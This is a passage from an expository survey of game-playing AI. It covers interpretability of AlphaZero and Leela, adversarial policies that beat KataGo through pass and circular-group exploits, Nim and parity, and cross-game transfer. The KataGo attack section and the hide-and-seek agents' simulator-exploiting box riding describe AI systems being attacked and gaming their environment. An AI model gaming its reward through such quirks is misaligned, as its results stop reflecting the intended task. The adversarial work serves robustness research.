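*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, also tested whether such weights affect play. The researchers used the method to find familiar strategic themes, then shifted the network's activations slightly towards a theme while it solved puzzles on that theme. The network solved more puzzles, and the gains were largest for the themes that the method had captured most accurately. McGrath and colleagues' probing included no such intervention, though this experiment covered human themes and not the new concepts.

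Four grandmasters, Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then tried to learn the new concepts. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, without any explanation in words, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

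| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score on the puzzles rose from 25% to 47%. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance weakened Black's king enough that, in one possible line, White could sacrifice the queen, which would lose if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever". On this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

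The study is weaker evidence of learning than it appears from the scores. Schut and colleagues describe no control group, such as grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games between the two tests. The participants may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, a possibility the researchers raise. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with so few puzzles, the second test could still have been easier by chance.

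The reported standard error also looks too small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But any 13 whole-number changes with that pattern and average have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

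It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned a concept in the ordinary sense. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what puzzles on the same concept have in common. The study supports the claim that AlphaZero's network contains useful chess ideas unfamiliar even to leading players, but it doesn't show that each list of weights corresponds to one idea a person could grasp and name.

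### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Planning is harder to detect in a network than a concept is, because a network that picks a winning sacrifice may have calculated the moves that follow or recognised a typical arrangement of pieces. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tried to separate these explanations in Leela Chess Zero. They switched off its tree search and studied only the network that proposes moves, which by itself is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

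Leela's network is convenient to study because it keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect its output for the knight move, even though the rook reaches that square only on the third move (counting each side's moves separately).

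The researchers tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle, then on a slightly altered board where a different move was best. They then reran it on the original puzzle, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If this lowered the winning move's probability, that square must have held information the choice depended on. To avoid measuring superficial pattern recognition, they chose alterations that strongly affected Leela but had little effect on a weaker network.

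Across 22,500 puzzles, the square where the piece would land on the third move was unusually important. Replacing its activations in a middle layer reduced the winning move's probability by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 or so squares with no special role, the largest effect in each puzzle was equivalent, on average, to a drop from 50% to only about 37%.

They also found one way this information reaches the decision. Leela's network contains 360 attention heads, components that pass information between squares. Each head has 4,096 numbers that set how much passes between each pair of squares. In one head, a single number often controls the flow from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Zeroing that number had a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095. In over 10% of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe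 could also predict the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

These results are much stronger evidence that Leela uses information about future moves than a probe alone could give, but they come from positions chosen to require look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. They do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

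*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move often affected the network's choice, by an amount that depended on the type of puzzle. A probe predicted the seventh move poorly, but better than the same probe on a network with random weights. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it considers more than one continuation.

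### Correct solutions that the output overrides

Leela's network can also find a solution and then fail to play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations after each layer directly into the part of the network that chooses moves, skipping the remaining layers. This gave them a policy for every layer, which they could test on puzzles and in full games.

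The policies' Elo rating rose with depth, from about 350 at the input to about 2,270 at the final output, with most of the gain in the last few layers. But in some puzzles, a middle layer preferred the winning move and the final output preferred another. Sandmann and colleagues used the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues and found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. In nearly half of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate.

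The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on them, the third move's landing square was again unusually important, and the same attention head carried information from that square back to the first move. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose.

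In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to favor safe play, which helps in ordinary games but makes it miss the win in these positions. The later layers did give more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, as measured by Stockfish's concepts.

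The researchers tested this explanation by adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's activations, chosen to reduce the weight it gives to the opponent's threats. Doing this just before the last layer recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new successes and 129 new failures. Adding random lists of numbers instead helped far less.

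The result supports the explanation but doesn't prove all of it. Puzzles reward bold moves, so almost any push towards bold play should help somewhat. With the same steering, the network solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so the steering must do more than remove an override. Sandmann and colleagues say they have no precise account of how the network implements its preference for safety, and they ran these causal tests on only one network.

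The training objective doesn't explain the forgotten puzzles either. On these puzzles, Leela's training search gave an average of 93% of its visits to the correct move, so it would have taught the network the right answer if the positions had come up in training. In actual play, enough search also corrects the mistake.

Finding an algorithm inside a network therefore isn't enough to predict what the network will do. In many positions, Leela's choice depends on simulated consequences, which meets the test for planning suggested by the counter game, but a learned habit can outweigh those consequences. A network can also calculate correctly and still give a wrong answer, so failures in play are an unreliable guide to what it can compute.

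### Planning without a search to copy

Leela's network learned to match the results of a tree search, so its look-ahead may be a compressed version of a procedure that programmers wrote. Sokoban can be used to test whether a network learns to look ahead without a tree search to imitate. Planning is useful in Sokoban because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle impossible to solve.

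In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a model-free Sokoban agent, which learned what to do directly from rewards and had neither a search procedure nor a model of the game. Its network was recurrent, meaning it processed the board repeatedly and kept a memory between passes.

The researchers trained probes to predict from the network's activations, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions map the agent's intended route. The map became more accurate when the agent had extra time to compute before moving. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different route, the agent often followed the new one, so the plan influenced its moves. The plans seemed to grow from the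 boxes and the targets at the same time, much like a search from both ends.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a similar agent. Certain activations mark the direction in which a box should leave each square. Small patterns of weights extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can form. The agent has learned a real planning procedure, but on boards larger than those used in training, the signal decays along long routes and the plan can fade before it is complete.

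These studies support the idea that a simple learning rule can produce planning, but they are not evidence about self-play, because Sokoban is a single-player puzzle. The designers also deserve some of the credit, because they chose a network that processes the same grid several times before each move, which gives a plan space and time to spread.

### The recipe as the explanation

All this work describes only parts of what the networks do. Timothy Lillicrap, one of AlphaZero's designers, and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that there may not be a short description of everything a trained network computes. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training its knowledge is spread over millions of weights. In their view, the compact way to explain such a network is to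 describe its learning rule, its architecture and the objective it was trained to meet.

The argument fits AlphaZero well. Its loss function can be written in one line, while even a perfect account of its weights might have to list thousands of chess patterns and their exceptions. The training recipe also explains some things that the weights alone do not, such as why a network has a preference for safety. Sandmann and colleagues traced that preference to the ordinary games Leela had trained on.

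Some trained networks can be usefully described at a level between the training procedure and the weights. The Sokoban agent plans by extending routes and erasing dead ends. This method takes a few sentences to explain, and it accounts for both successful plans and failures on large boards. Researchers don't yet know how far they can get in describing a chess network this way, since it has much more to store.

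The training recipe also leaves much of the resulting network's play undetermined. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times with the same settings but different random starting weights. In the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and strongly preferred another. Both replies are sound, so choosing one over the other does no harm. The forgotten puzzles do lead to lost games, and Leela's designers could not have predicted from its learning rule, architecture or objective which winning moves the finished network would find and then reject.

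## Where superhuman players fail

In actual play, enough search recovers the winning moves that Leela's network finds and then rejects. Search is much less reliable at correcting a mistake that Wang and colleagues discovered in KataGo. An opponent can deliberately cause this mistake from an empty board, using only legal moves.

### Training an opponent against a fixed KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat a copy of KataGo that could no longer learn. The attacker learned much as AlphaZero does, but only from its own turns, because copying KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo. In self-play, a program uses its own policy to predict its opponent's replies. The attacker's search instead used KataGo's policy for KataGo's turns, which required running a copy of KataGo but not access to its weights.

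The attacker started with random weights, and a random player learns little from losing every game to a superhuman one. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early version of KataGo, moved on to later versions as the attacker's win rate rose, and then gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used. KataGo's extra training targets, such as who will own each point, also helped the attacker learn from games it lost.

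Their first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It left stones in areas that KataGo controlled, KataGo passed without capturing them, and the attacker passed too. Under the computer rules used, KataGo then scored nothing for those areas. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them, but KataGo had trained on the computer rules. The attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

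The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 rematch games. They repeated the training against this version, and the resulting attacker used a completely different strategy.

### The circular group

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that surrounds two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

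The second attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to rescue the ring but doesn't take them, and the attacker eventually captures it, which decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, KataGo's estimate can stay high for many moves after the loss has become irreversible.

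Wang and colleagues measured how often the attack worked against different amounts of search. A visit is one simulation in the search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

They estimated that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, so more search helps but is too slow to be practical. The last win rate is also uncertain, because 36 wins in 50 games are compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%.

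These results put a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and each player takes each colour equally often, perfect play guarantees an average result of at least zero. At 4,096 visits, the attacker averages 0.957 − 0.043 = 0.914 against KataGo, and the best possible opponent would do at least as well. Self-play therefore left KataGo very far from the safe strategy that the minimax theorem guarantees exists.

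The second attacker used just under 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, but it still loses to amateurs. That is why it also served as an example of a cycle among strong players. Giving it more than 600 visits per move did not help, as one would expect if it wins by a trick rather than by reading further ahead.

The attack also works on other programs, though less often. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman Go programs. These rates are low, but the attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's. The attacker also loses to amateurs, so it should hardly ever beat a superhuman program.

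People can use the attack more effectively than the attacking program can. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the program's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used circular attacks to defeat programs including FineArt and Sai. A person could hardly do this by memorising a sequence of moves, so the programs must be making a fairly general mistake about circular groups.

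Wang and colleagues also looked for the source of the mistake inside the network. They compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25 but clearly different in a few parts of layer 26. Extra training on circular positions changed the same parts, so they are probably involved in the error, though nobody has worked out what they compute.

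### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version using 4,096 visits per move.

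Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and also tested two of their own. Their modest standard was that a program shouldn't make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, and that beating it reliably should take a lot of computation. They trained a new attacker against each defended program. The table gives the attackers' win rates. The rate for the December 2023 version at the higher level of search comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work.

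| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on circular positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo trained on circular positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The first defence also failed to prevent a new kind of mistake. In the "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't recapture, because Go forbids a move that repeats an earlier whole-board position. KataGo makes this mistake even though its input marks the moves that this rule forbids. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

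The second defence made KataGo harder to beat but did not make it safe. Over nine rounds, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It learned to beat all the earlier attackers, but the final attacker found another variant, using 26% as much computation as the defended program had. A separate attacker that took no part in these rounds used less than 5% of the defended program's computation. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

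The third defence tested a suggestion by KataGo's developer that convolution caused the weakness. A convolutional network might learn to judge whether a group is safe using a local method that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a transformer, using only its own self-play games. It reached roughly the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. The attack still worked, and even the original attacker, which had never played against this program, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed combining the two kinds of network. Tseng and colleagues describe the result as more robust on a set of circular positions but still vulnerable.

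Since convolution isn't the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program's copies share its weaknesses. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it by training a Go program with a different method, such as a varied population or the method behind DeepNash. A lack of examples can't be the whole explanation, because the first two defences gave KataGo many examples of circular groups, and it learned to handle those but not slightly different ones. To a human player, the variants look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against.

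A contributor to the online discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo almost has the right concepts, with one or two bugs, or has so many errors that somebody can always find another. Tseng and colleagues' results support an answer in between, since most of the reliable attacks belong to one family, but nine rounds of repairs did not block every attack in it. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't settle how well later versions would resist.

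### Nim and the nim-sum

The perfect evaluation of a Nim position is known and takes a few lines of arithmetic, whereas nobody knows exactly what one would look like for Go. Nim is like the counter game but with several heaps. On each turn a player chooses a heap and removes one or more counters from it, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find out who is winning, write each heap as a sum of different powers of two, which is the same as writing it in binary. For heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3, this gives:

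| Heap | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The nim-sum is the sum of the powers of two whose columns have an odd total. Here every total is even, so the nim-sum is zero and the player to move loses against correct play.

Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 contain one 8, two 4s, two 2s and five 1s. The counts of 8s and 1s are odd, so the nim-sum is 8 + 1 = 9 and the player to move can win. The only winning move is to remove the whole heap of nine, which takes away one 8 and one 1 and makes every count even.

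The rule works because any move from a position with even totals changes a single heap, and so makes at least one total odd. The other player can then make all the totals even again by picking a heap that contains the largest power of two with an odd total, and flipping that heap's binary digit in every column with an odd total. This makes the heap smaller, so it is a legal move. The empty board has even totals, so the player who keeps restoring them eventually takes the last counter.

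### Why part of the board gives no clue

Suppose one heap is hidden and is equally likely to hold any number of counters from zero to seven. If the visible heaps are 1, 2, 4 and 4, their nim-sum is 3, so the player to move loses only if the hidden heap holds three. If the visible heaps are 1, 2, 4 and 5, their nim-sum is 2, and the player to move loses only if the hidden heap holds two. As long as every visible heap is smaller than eight, the chance of a losing position is always one in eight, so the visible heaps give no information about who is winning.

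Chess positions, unlike Nim positions, can be judged roughly from part of the board. If a corner is covered and White is a queen ahead on the rest, White is probably winning. A network can learn that queens are valuable long before it learns anything subtler, and this already improves its play. Nim offers no such first step, because who is winning depends on whether each column total is odd or even (its parity), and one unseen counter can change the result.

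This breaks AlphaZero's learning loop, which needs value estimates that are at least roughly right. If the estimates are guesses, the search only averages those guesses unless it reaches the end of the game, and the network is then trained to match the search's output. Game results can also mislead the network, because a winning position counts as bad if the player then makes a mistake and loses. In chess, the results of many similar positions tend to correct such errors. But in Nim, adding one counter to any heap of a losing position makes it a winning one, so a position's value is hard to estimate from similar positions.

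A program can still memorise positions one by one, working back from the end of the game, as in the seven-row table for the counter game. But the number of positions grows very quickly with the number of heaps.

### What happened when a program tried to learn Nim

In *Impartial Games* (2022, published in *Machine Learning* in 2026), Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards with five, six and seven heaps. The first heap held one counter, the second three, the third five and so on. These boards have 3,840, 46,080 and 645,120 possible positions, so even the largest has far fewer than chess.

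With five heaps, the network's top-ranked move was correct far more often than a random move, but with seven it was hardly better than random. The value estimates for seven heaps were about as accurate as a coin toss. The seven-heap program still gained rating points against its own earlier versions for a while before it stopped improving, so its rating was a misleading measure of how well it had learned the game.

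Move accuracy is better evidence here than value accuracy. Zhou and Riis report that the five-heap value network reached 90% accuracy, but a program that called every position a win would also score 90%, because 384 of the 3,840 positions are lost for the player to move.

The learning was uneven across positions. At the start of the five-heap game, the policy gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, which removes all nine counters from the largest heap. With two counters missing from the heap of seven, the correct move is to take seven of the nine, but the policy gave 97.4% to taking eight. In a search of more than four million simulations, only about nine went to the correct move. In the seven-heap starting position, taking seven counters from the heap of eleven wins, but a search of the same size gave that move only about 1% of its visits.

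Zhou and Riis conclude that their program could handle fewer than ten heaps in Nim, though one might have expected fifty or more. They tested no more than seven, with a small network and at most 100 simulations per move, so more computation would probably raise the limit. They say they did not set out to prove that AlphaZero can't master Nim.

They also ran two controlled tests to see whether the network or the training method was at fault. In the first, they replaced the network with a table that stored a separate policy and value for each five-heap position, and left the training unchanged. After 500 rounds, the table's policy was correct in about 80% of positions, roughly twice the network's accuracy. The training method therefore works on this board, and the network is the limitation. As in chess, though, a table is not a solution for larger boards.

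In the second test, each player owned some of the heaps and could take counters only from those. The network learned to play this version correctly within ten rounds, which shows that the program and its board encoding were sound. The result is weaker evidence about parity, because the new game is easier in almost every respect. The best move is always to take one counter and save the rest.

### Champions and experts

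Zhou and Riis propose two standards for judging such programs. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent when the game starts from its usual position. An expert finds the best move in every position legal play can reach.

Their example is a Nim board with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. After that, every move removes a single counter, so neither player can make a mistake. A program that has memorised this opening is a champion. To be an expert, it must also choose the right move when the heap of two is still there and some of the single counters have gone. That move depends on whether the number of single counters left is odd or even.

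By this standard, Leela is not an expert at chess. Zhou and Riis constructed a chess position that works like a small version of Nim, in which Leela's policy gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning one 20.7%. Search corrected this almost immediately. In another position, from a game against Stockfish, Leela examined over a million positions without finding a forced checkmate in five moves, which a conventional alpha-beta search would normally find at once.

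A champion that is not an expert can still do well in practice, because it can steer the game towards positions it knows. KataGo's failure is more serious because KataGo isn't a champion either. An attacker can start from an empty board, play by the rules and still steer the game into positions that KataGo misjudges. KataGo's ability to beat every human had seemed good evidence that it was a champion, but those humans had not been looking for this mistake.

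### Showing the network the previous position

Zhou and Riis's network received only the current board, which is all a perfect player needs. Riis later showed that knowing the previous position can make the problem much easier. Suppose a player has left heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, which have a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent reduces the 7 to 4. This removes a 2 and a 1, so the player can return the nim-sum to zero by removing a 2 and a 1 elsewhere, for example by taking the whole heap of 3. The player only has to compare two boards and undo the effect of one move, without calculating the nim-sum of all the heaps.

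Riis (2024) tested this in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* by training networks on correct answers. *NIM*, Queen Mary University of London's demonstration page for the work, reports that a network shown only the current board tends to stay near chance, while one that also sees the previous board can learn the restoring rule. But the rule works only if the previous position had a nim-sum of zero, so it doesn't help a player reach such a position. These experiments don't show that a program would discover the rule through self-play, but they do show that a small change to the input, made by someone who understands the game, can greatly affect what a network learns.

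### How much the failures count

KataGo was bound to have weaknesses because, as Wang and colleagues point out, perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. But that doesn't explain why a superhuman player should have a weakness that amateurs can avoid. Complexity can't excuse self-play's mistakes in Nim, because a person with a pencil can play it perfectly.

People have blind spots too, and comparing them with KataGo is not entirely fair, because nobody can freeze a professional player and train a program against them for thousands of games. Human experts may have equally bad weaknesses that nobody has found. Enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for years before anyone publicly exploited its blind spot. Riis (2024) observes in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks* that people can't judge a Nim position at a glance either. They have to calculate, and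 most who know the rule probably learned it from someone else.

Humans and KataGo differ more clearly in how they respond once a weakness is discovered. Tseng and colleagues note that novices can easily learn from an explanation how to defend against circular attacks. KataGo trained on many more games and still lost to variants of the attacks. Its weights are also fixed during a match, so it can lose the same way a hundred times in a row, while a human opponent would become suspicious after the first few games. Some of the human advantage therefore comes from continuing to learn and being able to use an explanation, two abilities that KataGo's designers did not give it.

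A defender of self-play can also object that parity is hard for neural networks however they learn. Zhou and Riis cite a good deal of research supporting this, including some of their own earlier work, in which a modest share of wrong labels reduced a network's accuracy to chance. The difficulty can be overcome, since PonderNet, a network designed to adjust how long it computes, came close to perfect accuracy. But in the test with the table, too, the difficulty came from the network, not the training method, so Nim is poor evidence against self-play in particular.

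The objection still concedes that the single-game claim depends on the game. A learning rule that adjusts a network by small steps needs a game in which partial knowledge helps, and chess and Go happen to be such games. The length of a game's solution is a poor predictor of whether the method will find it. Nim is not the only exception, since the Sprague–Grundy theorem, from the 1930s, shows that every position in a finite game where both players have the same moves and the last to move wins is equivalent to a single Nim heap.

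A different network might do better. Riis proved that a restricted class of shallow networks can't compute parity for boards of every size. He described a network that avoids this limit by reading the heaps one at a time and keeping a running total, but he has not trained one to do this. Zhou and Riis's network also read the board in sequence and had a memory that could have held such a total, but it did not learn to keep one through self-play.

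## Whether a trained player can use its skill on new tasks

Someone who can calculate a nim-sum for three heaps can do it for thirty. To find out whether a network's skill carries over in this way, researchers have to keep its weights and give it a new task. Training a fresh network with the same learning rule doesn't test this, because the new network gets nothing from the old one. AlphaZero used a separate network for each game, so its results are evidence only about the method. A general method could still produce only players that are each limited to one game.

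### Moving a network to another board game

Researchers normally train AlphaZero-style programs from scratch for every game. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, instead reused the weights from one game or variant in another. The networks in such programs usually end in layers with a fixed number of outputs, one for each possible move, so they can't run on a board of another size. Soemers and colleagues used fully convolutional networks, which work on any size of board.

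The researchers also had to match the inputs between games. They used Ludii, a system that describes more than 500 games in a common format, so the weights that had processed "player one's pieces" in one game could do the same in another. When two games had differently named pieces, a program compared the written rules for each piece and paired the most similar ones.

Each network trained for 20 hours on its own game. It then played a second game against a network that had trained for 20 hours on that one. The researchers measured this zero-shot transfer, meaning performance without further training, and repeated the match after the transferred network had trained for 20 more hours on the second game. These are some of its win rates:

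| Trained on | Tested on | No further training | After 20 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 9 by 9 | Hex, 19 by 19 | 100% | 100% |
| Hex, 19 by 19 | Hex, 9 by 9 | 0% | 48% |
| Minishogi (5 by 5) | Shogi (9 by 9) | 97% | 87% |
| Shogi | Minishogi | 0% | 36% |
| Gomoku (five in a row) | Connect6 (six in a row) | 37% | 95% |
| Hex, 11 by 11 | Misère Hex, 11 by 11 | 0% | 98% |
| Hex, 19 by 19 | Misère Hex, 11 by 11 | 0% | 3% |
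| Diagonal Hex, 13 by 13 | Hex, 13 by 13 | 0% | 0% |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the transferred networks were often beating opponents that had barely learned the game. Games on a large board take longer, so a network gets much less training in 20 hours on a large board than on a small one. A network trained on Hasami Shogi, which has only one type of piece per player, won 53% of its games at full shogi, which has fourteen. That result probably reflects the weakness of the shogi network more than the similarity of the games.

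The comparison in the last column also favours the transferred networks, which had 40 hours of training in total against their opponents' 20, so a score above 50% doesn't prove that training on the first game helped more than extra training on the second would have. Even with this advantage, some networks trained on Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count, lost every game of ordinary Hex after the additional training. Their earlier training had left them worse off than starting from random weights would have. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the connection rules may differ too much, or that the value estimates were badly wrong because draws are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex.

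Networks rarely succeeded immediately when transferred to a different game. The researchers tried every pairing of six games in which players win by making a line. In 27 of the 30 pairings, the transferred network won fewer than 5% of its games without further training. After further training, every score was at least 43%, and the three above 90% were all in Connect6, which has by far the largest board.

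Misère Hex is the most informative case. It uses the same board and pieces as Hex, but the player who would normally win loses. The counter game shows how a good policy for one goal can be a very bad one for the opposite goal. With five counters left, an agent that has learned the normal rules takes two, to leave three. If taking the last counter loses, the opponent then takes two more and the agent has to take the last one. The agent would have won by taking one counter instead.

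The Hex network's input describes the position but not the aim of the game, so the network had no way to detect that the aim had changed. Both players searched with 800 simulations per move, using the correct rules of misère Hex, but the transferred networks still didn't win a game. After 20 hours of retraining, the network from the 11-by-11 board won 98% of its games. Apparently, much of what it had learned about connections was still useful once retraining had corrected how it applied that knowledge. The network from the 19-by-19 board reached only 3%, so retraining doesn't reliably make this correction.

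### Hide-and-seek and five tests

A player might learn broader skills in a less abstract game. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around an area with walls, boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

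At each time step, every hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. Agents lost points for leaving the play area but gained none for touching a box or a ramp. They learned by self-play with PPO, as the Generals.io agent later did.

At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to push boxes together into a shelter and lock them. The seekers learned to bring a ramp and jump in after another 75 million games. Within 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there before building the shelter.

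New strategies kept appearing after the researchers expected them to stop. After 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents move themselves without touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box could hold it and carry it along. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

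Agents developed more strategies when their training worlds varied more. Six strategies appeared when team sizes, boxes and walls varied. Four appeared without the walls, and two appeared with one agent per team, fixed boxes and fixed starting positions. The agents also coped with worlds slightly beyond their training. The hiders' scores declined only gradually when the researchers raised the maximum number of hiders from three to six or added one or two ramps.

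Baker and colleagues tested for transfer with five single-agent tasks they devised, which used the same controls and kinds of object as hide-and-seek. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents that started from random weights and with agents trained beforehand to explore through rewards for reaching situations they had rarely encountered.

| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
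| Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| Find a box, lock it and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from random weights, but slower to learn |

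Surprisingly, hiders that had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games had no advantage when they had to build one to hide a cylinder. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the rest of hide-and-seek to be reused separately. On this view, the gains on the other tasks came from general features, such as ways of representing where things are.

Copies of the agents saved at different stages of training support this. On the two building tasks, agents saved before any tool use had appeared did about as well as later ones. Agents got steadily better at returning to the starting point, which depends on memory, and the final agents did 20% better than the earliest. The earliest agents were much better than any others at counting hidden boxes, but they lost this ability with further training.

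The test made it somewhat harder for skills to transfer, though. The researchers replaced the final layer of each network with random weights before every task, so even an agent with a perfectly reusable building skill would have had to relearn how to turn its internal features into actions. They also ran most comparisons only three times, which makes small differences uncertain.

One of the six strategies, riding a box, could not transfer to the real world because it works only through a quirk in the simulator. The reward did not favor strategies that would work elsewhere.

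### Many games in one world

A hide-and-seek agent only ever pursues one goal, so its training does little to separate its skills from that goal. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) varied the goal as well. XLand, their simulated world at DeepMind, combines computer-generated landscapes with goals built from simple relations. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or else to see an opponent who isn't holding it. The agent receives an image from its own point of view and a description of its goal.

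Each task included other players. The first opponents and partners either stood still or moved at random, and the best agent from each of five generations then joined them. XLand therefore used a form of self-play, but most of the variety came from the landscapes and goals.

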